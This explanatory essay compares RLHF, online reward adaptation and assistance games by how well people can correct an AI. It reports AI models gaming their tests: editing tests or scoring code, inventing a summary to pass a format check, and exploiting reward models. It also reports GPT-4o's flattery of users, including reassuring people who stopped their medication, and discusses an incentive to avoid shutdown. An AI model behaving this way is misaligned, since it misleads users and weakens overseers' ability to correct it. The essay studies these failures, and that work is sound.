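# Online reward adaptation, RLHF reward models and assistance games: which lets people keep correcting an AI

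## Three designs for learning what people want, and what it means to correct them

People can rarely write down what they want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), online reward adaptation and assistance games are three ways for an AI agent to learn it from them. RLHF trains a model of human judgments and uses it as the agent's objective. Online reward adaptation keeps revising the objective as users react to what the agent does. In an assistance game, only the human knows the objective, and the agent has to infer it. The designs differ in what happens when people notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong thing and try to change it.

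### Reinforcement learning and its proxies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. A reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a number, yields 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's policy is its rule for choosing actions. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly; training then shifts the policy towards choices that earned more reward. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

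$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward function, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Once training ends, a policy runs without the reward function, so changing the reward function doesn't affect the AI's behavior until the policy is retrained. Standard reinforcement learning also treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, so it makes no provision for people who change their minds about what to reward.

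A thermostat's reward is easy to write, but a reward for a robot scrambling an egg is harder. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and that a simple function often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anybody. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists proxies in current use, including user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

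Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but the researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

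Language models do the same with software. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every frontier model tested exploited its task specification in most of eight settings. In one setting, the model has to summarize an article but the file is empty, and it invents a summary because the checking code looks only at the format. The paper also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Part of that increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to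 cheat.

Even with a correct reward function, an agent can learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gave a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. The reward had no error to fix, but changing the training levels helped. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was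 enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

### One request, three assistants

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "improve my fitness".

Under RLHF, people judged fitness advice before this user asked for any. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and a language model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

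The reward model turns choices into numbers by way of a simple assumption, which Christiano and colleagues had used for clips of robots and video games. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

Training picks the scores that best fit the recorded choices, so a score predicts only what a rater would choose. For the fitness request, a rater would have read two exercise plans and picked the one that looked better. The procedure doesn't include a check on whether anybody got fitter. The raters are also not the user. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

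Developers usually freeze the reward model while the policy trains against it, though RLHF doesn't require this. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and also tested collecting them all at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. The early comparisons covered only situations that an unskilled agent gets into. Ouyang and colleagues note that their training steps can be repeated, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh feedback. By 2026, according to the RLHF Book, leading models go through many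 rounds of training, and RLHF is one component among several. The reward model stays fixed between rounds, and the developer decides when the next round starts.

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent that learns from the rater's advance opinion cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They would build the reward from grounded signals, which are measurements taken from the world. For the fitness request, the reward would be some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps. A neural network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction would then adjust that network.

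Suppose the first version of the reward gives steps a lot of weight, and the assistant prescribes so much walking that the user's knees hurt. The user reports being unhappy, the weight on steps falls, and the assistant begins to learn from the revised reward. In this bilevel loop, the agent maximizes a reward function while an outer process adjusts that function to raise user feedback. Silver and Sutton expect such a loop to gradually correct misaligned rewards in many cases, but not to guarantee perfect alignment. They sketch it as one possible approach and report no experiment with it.

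In an assistance game, the assistant is never given the objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, whose parameters only the human knows at first. "Improve my fitness" might mean losing weight, running ten kilometres, or climbing the stairs without getting out of breath, and the assistant starts with a probability for each. These probabilities shift if the user skips every run but turns up for every swim, or objects to a weigh-in. Asking a question can help, because a wrong guess lowers the shared reward. Flattery does not raise the reward in itself, because the reward depends on the user's actual goal, and the user's approval is only evidence about that goal.

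The designers still have to supply a range of possible goals and a model of how people with a given goal behave. An error in either is called misspecification. If the range leaves out "recover from an injury", the assistant can observe the user skipping runs for months and only grow more confident in some other explanation.

### The correction channel

The correction channel is the route by which people's later judgments change what the agent pursues. Comparing the designs means asking who or what delivers the correction, what the agent gains by steering or ignoring it, and how late it can arrive and still help.

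With a frozen reward model, the fitness user cannot change the objective directly. A complaint has an effect only if the developer collects it, gathers new comparisons and retrains. In the bilevel loop, the user's own satisfaction serves as the correction signal, and a learned network has to infer whether the user was dissatisfied with the walking, the early hours or a bad week at work. In an assistance game, anything the user does can serve as a correction, including things the user never meant as feedback.

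The agent's incentives around feedback differ just as much. A policy trained against a frozen reward model gains nothing by influencing future ratings, because they don't enter its reward, but it does gain by exploiting errors in the old ones. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can mistake unhelpful answers for good ones, so that training rewards deception. The bilevel loop makes live satisfaction the top-level target, so an assistant might raise it more easily by persuading the user that the programme is working than by making it work. Whether training would find that strategy depends on details of the loop that the sketch doesn't specify. In the assistance game, an assistant that ignores an objection throws away information about the reward it is trying to earn, at least while it remains unsure what the user wants.

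Whether a correction comes in time depends partly on the design and partly on the harm. Sore knees heal, so a correction after three weeks is still useful. A correction may come too late for a torn ligament or a heart condition that the user discovers years later, and no feedback scheme can act on a harm before somebody notices it. Even after the user complains, a frozen reward model doesn't change until the developer's next training round, and the bilevel loop doesn't change the assistant's behavior until the policy has learned from the new reward. The assistance-game assistant can respond with its next action. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

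People can correct an agent's reward, correct its trained policy or switch it off, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. OpenAI encountered this in a harmless case, when its models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread to answers given without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool, immediately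 noticed the habit. Since repairing the reward had not corrected that model, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in its prompt.

RLHF lets a developer correct both the reward and the policy, but doing so requires new data and another training run. The bilevel loop corrects the reward routinely and depends on continued learning to carry the correction over to the policy. The CoinRun result gives some reason to doubt that this will work, because the agent there pursued a different goal even though the reward was correct throughout. In an assistance game, an assistant that has only misjudged the user's goal can be corrected without changing the reward or retraining the policy. The policy takes the whole history of both players' actions as its input, so an objection is enough to change the assistant's behaviour. If the policy itself is faulty, somebody has to train it again.

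An operator can switch an agent off without a better reward or time for retraining, but only if the agent does not prevent it. Langosco and colleagues mention resistance to shutdown among the dangers of a highly advanced system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Nothing in the structure of RLHF or the bilevel loop makes the agent accept shutdown, so the operator has to add the switch from outside. If anything, a fitness reward that accumulates only while the assistant is running gives it an incentive to avoid being switched off. In an assistance game, a user's attempt to switch the assistant off is evidence about what the user wants. Under some assumptions, that evidence gives the assistant a reason to defer, which means letting the human's decision override its own.

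## Fixed reward models: the overoptimization experiments

A developer who freezes a reward model has to decide how long to train the policy against it. At first, people prefer the answers that score higher. If training continues, the score usually keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, known as overoptimization, as the normal course of training against a fixed reward model. Since 2022, several groups have measured the point at which answers start to get worse and what affects it.

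### The loss and the penalty

Each comparison in the reward model's training data consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the rater preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

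Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the network gives to answer $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry form, which makes the same assumption about raters' choices as InstructGPT. If the network scores the preferred answer one point above the other, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

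The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Using these predictive scores as rewards is a further step, and Bai and colleagues admit there is "no good reason" to use the score itself. They used it for simplicity, since earlier work had done the same.

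During reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ then earns the following reward for an answer $y$:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The starting policy $\pi_0$ is the language model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gave a certain answer once in 1,000 tries and the trained policy gives it once in 10. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. The average of this logarithm over the trained policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, in nats.

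*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers where the reward model was accurate. In practice the penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the average penalty was below 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary.

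### A reward model in place of people

Finding the turning point with human raters would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The policies were GPT-3 series models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, so the numerical results reflect the models of that time, but later studies have kept the set-up.

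The experiment used two methods of optimization, reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which does not. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The divergence for best-of-n can be calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

KL divergence grows like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against its square root, $d$. Two curves fitted the results:

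$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both curves, $a$ determines the early gain and $b$ the later loss. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

A best-of-n curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, reaches zero. This happens at $d = a/2b = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gold score there is $a^2/4b = 1.25$. It falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$ and to zero at $d = 5$, where the policy is no better than when it started. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach $d = 5$, so the computation required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty on divergence,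 its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Scores for individual prompts are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing from ten answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge.

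That last score shows that the gold model is itself bad at scoring riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Overoptimization against real people could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

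### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected true reward of 1. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so with this kind of noise the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

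Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps writing longer answers after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Ackermann and colleagues make the argument precise. A reward model has limited capacity, so it cannot match human judgment everywhere. Training finds the weights that best fit human judgments of the answers the starting policy tends to give. As the policy changes, different weights generally fit its new answers best. Adding more comparisons of the starting policy's answers only brings the reward model closer to the best fit for those answers. In their analysis, standard RLHF may miss the best policy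 even with unlimited data and training.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak was further out and higher. The constant $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, while for reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed. In the worked example, halving $b$ would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

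The small effect of policy size on overoptimization surprised Gao and colleagues. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence that more capable policies do not exploit a reward model any harder, because the experiment compared only two sizes, and later evidence on stronger agents is less reassuring. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

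The KL penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. A developer could have got the same result by ending training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

How far could a developer get by buying more labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about any others. The best of $2M$ random draws beats the average by at most about $s\sqrt{2\log 2M}$, so no policy can gain more than that from the comparisons. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of a starting point chosen without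 knowledge of the rewards cannot gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, which gives

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

The full result includes a factor for the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even without this factor, the returns from more comparisons diminish severely. Doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The result also implies that a developer should let the allowed divergence grow only with the logarithm of $M$, so twice as many comparisons justify only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

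Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They have not yet tested the prediction with human raters.

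Bai and colleagues had earlier found signs of overoptimization in real human comparisons. They trained a reward model on each half of their data, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors, because two models trained on similar data may share them.

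### Correcting a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model has no way to detect its own errors. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. A reward model can also be wrong with high confidence. On a question about American elections, the one trained by Bai and colleagues scored a reply that falsely claimed a Google search and gave the wrong number of presidential electors much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing the answer.

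Someone outside the training run has to notice the problem, for example by asking people to compare the policy's answers at different stages of training. The developers then have to find the cause and retrain. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness. Raters collecting the harmlessness data had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of good replies to difficult requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have raters choose the best reply in future.

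### Refreshing the reward model

The natural remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues drew this lesson from their Pong agent, which volleyed endlessly because a reward predictor trained only on early comparisons had captured just part of the true reward. Bai and colleagues used weekly updates to address a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. Each round, their best policies wrote new answers for raters to compare, and the researchers trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. Gao and colleagues estimated how much such rounds should help. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with one round. By this formula, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

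*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the rater. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds that each restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive even at that divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimization. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy each round worked best. When each round continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, although the reward model kept receiving new labels. Improving the reward therefore did not repair a policy that had already learned from a bad one. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so larger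 systems may recover more easily.

Other researchers refresh the reward model without new human judgments. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. On a summarization task, the resulting summaries beat reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time according to a gold model, up from 62.9 percent with standard training. In a separate single run, much of the gain came from measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) labels the newer policy's answers as better than the older policy's and trains the reward model on those labels. The policy improved greatly on standard benchmarks judged by GPT-4. But if the newer policy has learned to exploit the reward model, training on these labels can make the reward model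 score the exploit highly. The method filters out suspicious pairs, but it uses the reward model's own scores to find them. New human labels can also be wasted. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good answer and two bad ones, in which an existing method can spend an extremely long time collecting comparisons of the two bad ones. Refreshing the reward model reduces overoptimization, but how well it works depends on which answers people judge, and nobody has shown that it removes the problem.

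### What freezing protects

An advantage of freezing the reward model is that the policy cannot change its reward function during training, unless it can tamper with the computers that run the reward model. The policy can still find answers that the reward model scores too highly, but it cannot make the reward model score them any higher.

A developer can also test a frozen reward before using it and rely on it staying the same throughout training. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models for gender bias using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered words, and found no substantial bias. If the reward kept changing, they would have to repeat the test after every update. Periodic refreshing weakens this protection somewhat, because raters next judge the policy's own answers. Using live user ratings as a reward weakens it more, because the policy can then earn reward by pleasing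 the people who rate it.

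## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings added to the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' ratings. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes it reassuring people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

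### Several rewards at once

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals together. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y),$$

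where $r_i$ is the score that signal $i$ gives to answer $y$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If a change moves 0.1 of the weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal, the candid answer still wins, by 0.76 to 0.69. After three such changes, it loses by 0.60 to 0.75. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the candid answer win every time, and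 OpenAI did find that each of its changes looked beneficial individually.

Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons used in ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees two answers and can tell if one is more honest. A ChatGPT user usually rates a single answer, and also wrote the question. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiments, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the thumbs ratings, and that this model proved too easy to overoptimize.

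It is unclear how much of the fault came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only that signal. The system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before every conversation, may have contributed too. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the launch prompt had unintended effects. A leaked copy included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the teams who examined the update blamed its training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

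### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

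OpenAI had reviewed the new version fairly thoroughly before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and safety evaluations aimed mostly at malicious users. Staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users on the old one. The offline results generally looked good and the test users liked the model. But none of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for it in 2022.

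The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User approval had helped train the model and was now helping decide whether to release it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and gave users a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. Users preferred answers from a version called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. Picking the most popular candidate is a small-scale form of best-of-n sampling, with user approval as the proxy, and carries the same risk.

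Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers worried mostly about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account the company had a warning, but it launched the model because test users were positive. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

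Lambert rejects the suspicion, common among AI researchers he knows, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories told him that they weren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Both accounts could be right, since a company that chooses which models to release by their popularity can end up with a flattering one without intending to.

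Test users had liked the model that the public objected to. This may be partly because the two groups were different people, as the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. But users who give a thumbs-up are also judging only one answer, and praise is pleasant the first time. The fault becomes obvious over many conversations, or when users compare notes online and find that ChatGPT flatters all of them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

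### Rollback as a form of correction

A rollback corrects the policy directly by restoring old weights. For this, OpenAI needed a working earlier version, control of the servers, and managers willing to admit the mistake. The model could not interfere with any of these. OpenAI could act without knowing which signal had caused the trouble, collecting new judgments, or waiting for a training run.

But a rollback also restores the earlier version's faults. OpenAI went back to a release from late March, called GG internally, which was sycophantic as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When each update bundles many changes, undoing one fault means giving up unrelated improvements,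 and more of them are lost with each version rolled back.

A rollback also cannot undo past conversations. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. The cases do not establish how many people would have been safe with a more candid chatbot.

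In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that they had lost the rapport they had built with the old model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying users. GPT-4o did nothing to resist its replacement, but users' attachment to a model can make it harder for the developer to retire it.

### If ratings had been the top-level goal

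OpenAI has not reported running a loop that adjusted the reward to raise user ratings, so we can only infer what such a loop would have done in April. In the example above, flattering answers get better ratings. An outer process like the one in Silver and Sutton's bilevel loop would therefore keep moving weight away from the primary signal, because that signal held ratings down. Complaints would have had no effect unless they arrived as ratings. If HH had stayed as popular as it was in the A/B test, the rollback would have lowered ratings, and the loop would have begun to reverse it.

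Even so, the model might not have kept getting more flattering. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second difference was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot was already biased, giving 63 percent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. If so, a model repeatedly trained on user ratings would settle near that amount, and the ratings would not push it lower.

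A moderate amount of sycophancy may do little damage in many decisions. Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because people still picked up useful information and made some allowance for the flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. But the decisions were mostly standard economics problems, and a person who wants to hear that it is fine to stop taking medication may make less allowance.

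### Would better feedback have caught it?

Defenders of learning from users can reply that OpenAI asked for the wrong feedback. Someone who spends their savings on a cereal cafe will think less of the advice a year later. OpenAI first responded by promising to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Schulman's remark points to another remedy, having someone other than the user judge the answers.

Either might have helped, but a longer horizon is not enough by itself. HH did well on daily return rates, which reflect more than a single answer, so counting returns would have strengthened the case for it. Waiting for slower evidence would also have left the model in use for longer, unless OpenAI had kept it in a small trial. And a user may never connect a harm with the advice that led to it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405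 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy, but the two experiments made different comparisons. The Stanford experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a more sycophantic one. People may well prefer some flattery to none and still find a lot of it tiresome. The Stanford participants were also thinking about personal conflicts, where agreement is more welcome and nobody can look up the right answer.

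### Sycophancy in later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it still paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

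OpenAI made sycophancy part of the reward for GPT-5, which was released that month. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations like those in real traffic, and trained the model on the scores. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the model could have learned forms of flattery that the scores miss.

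OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier, reporting that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

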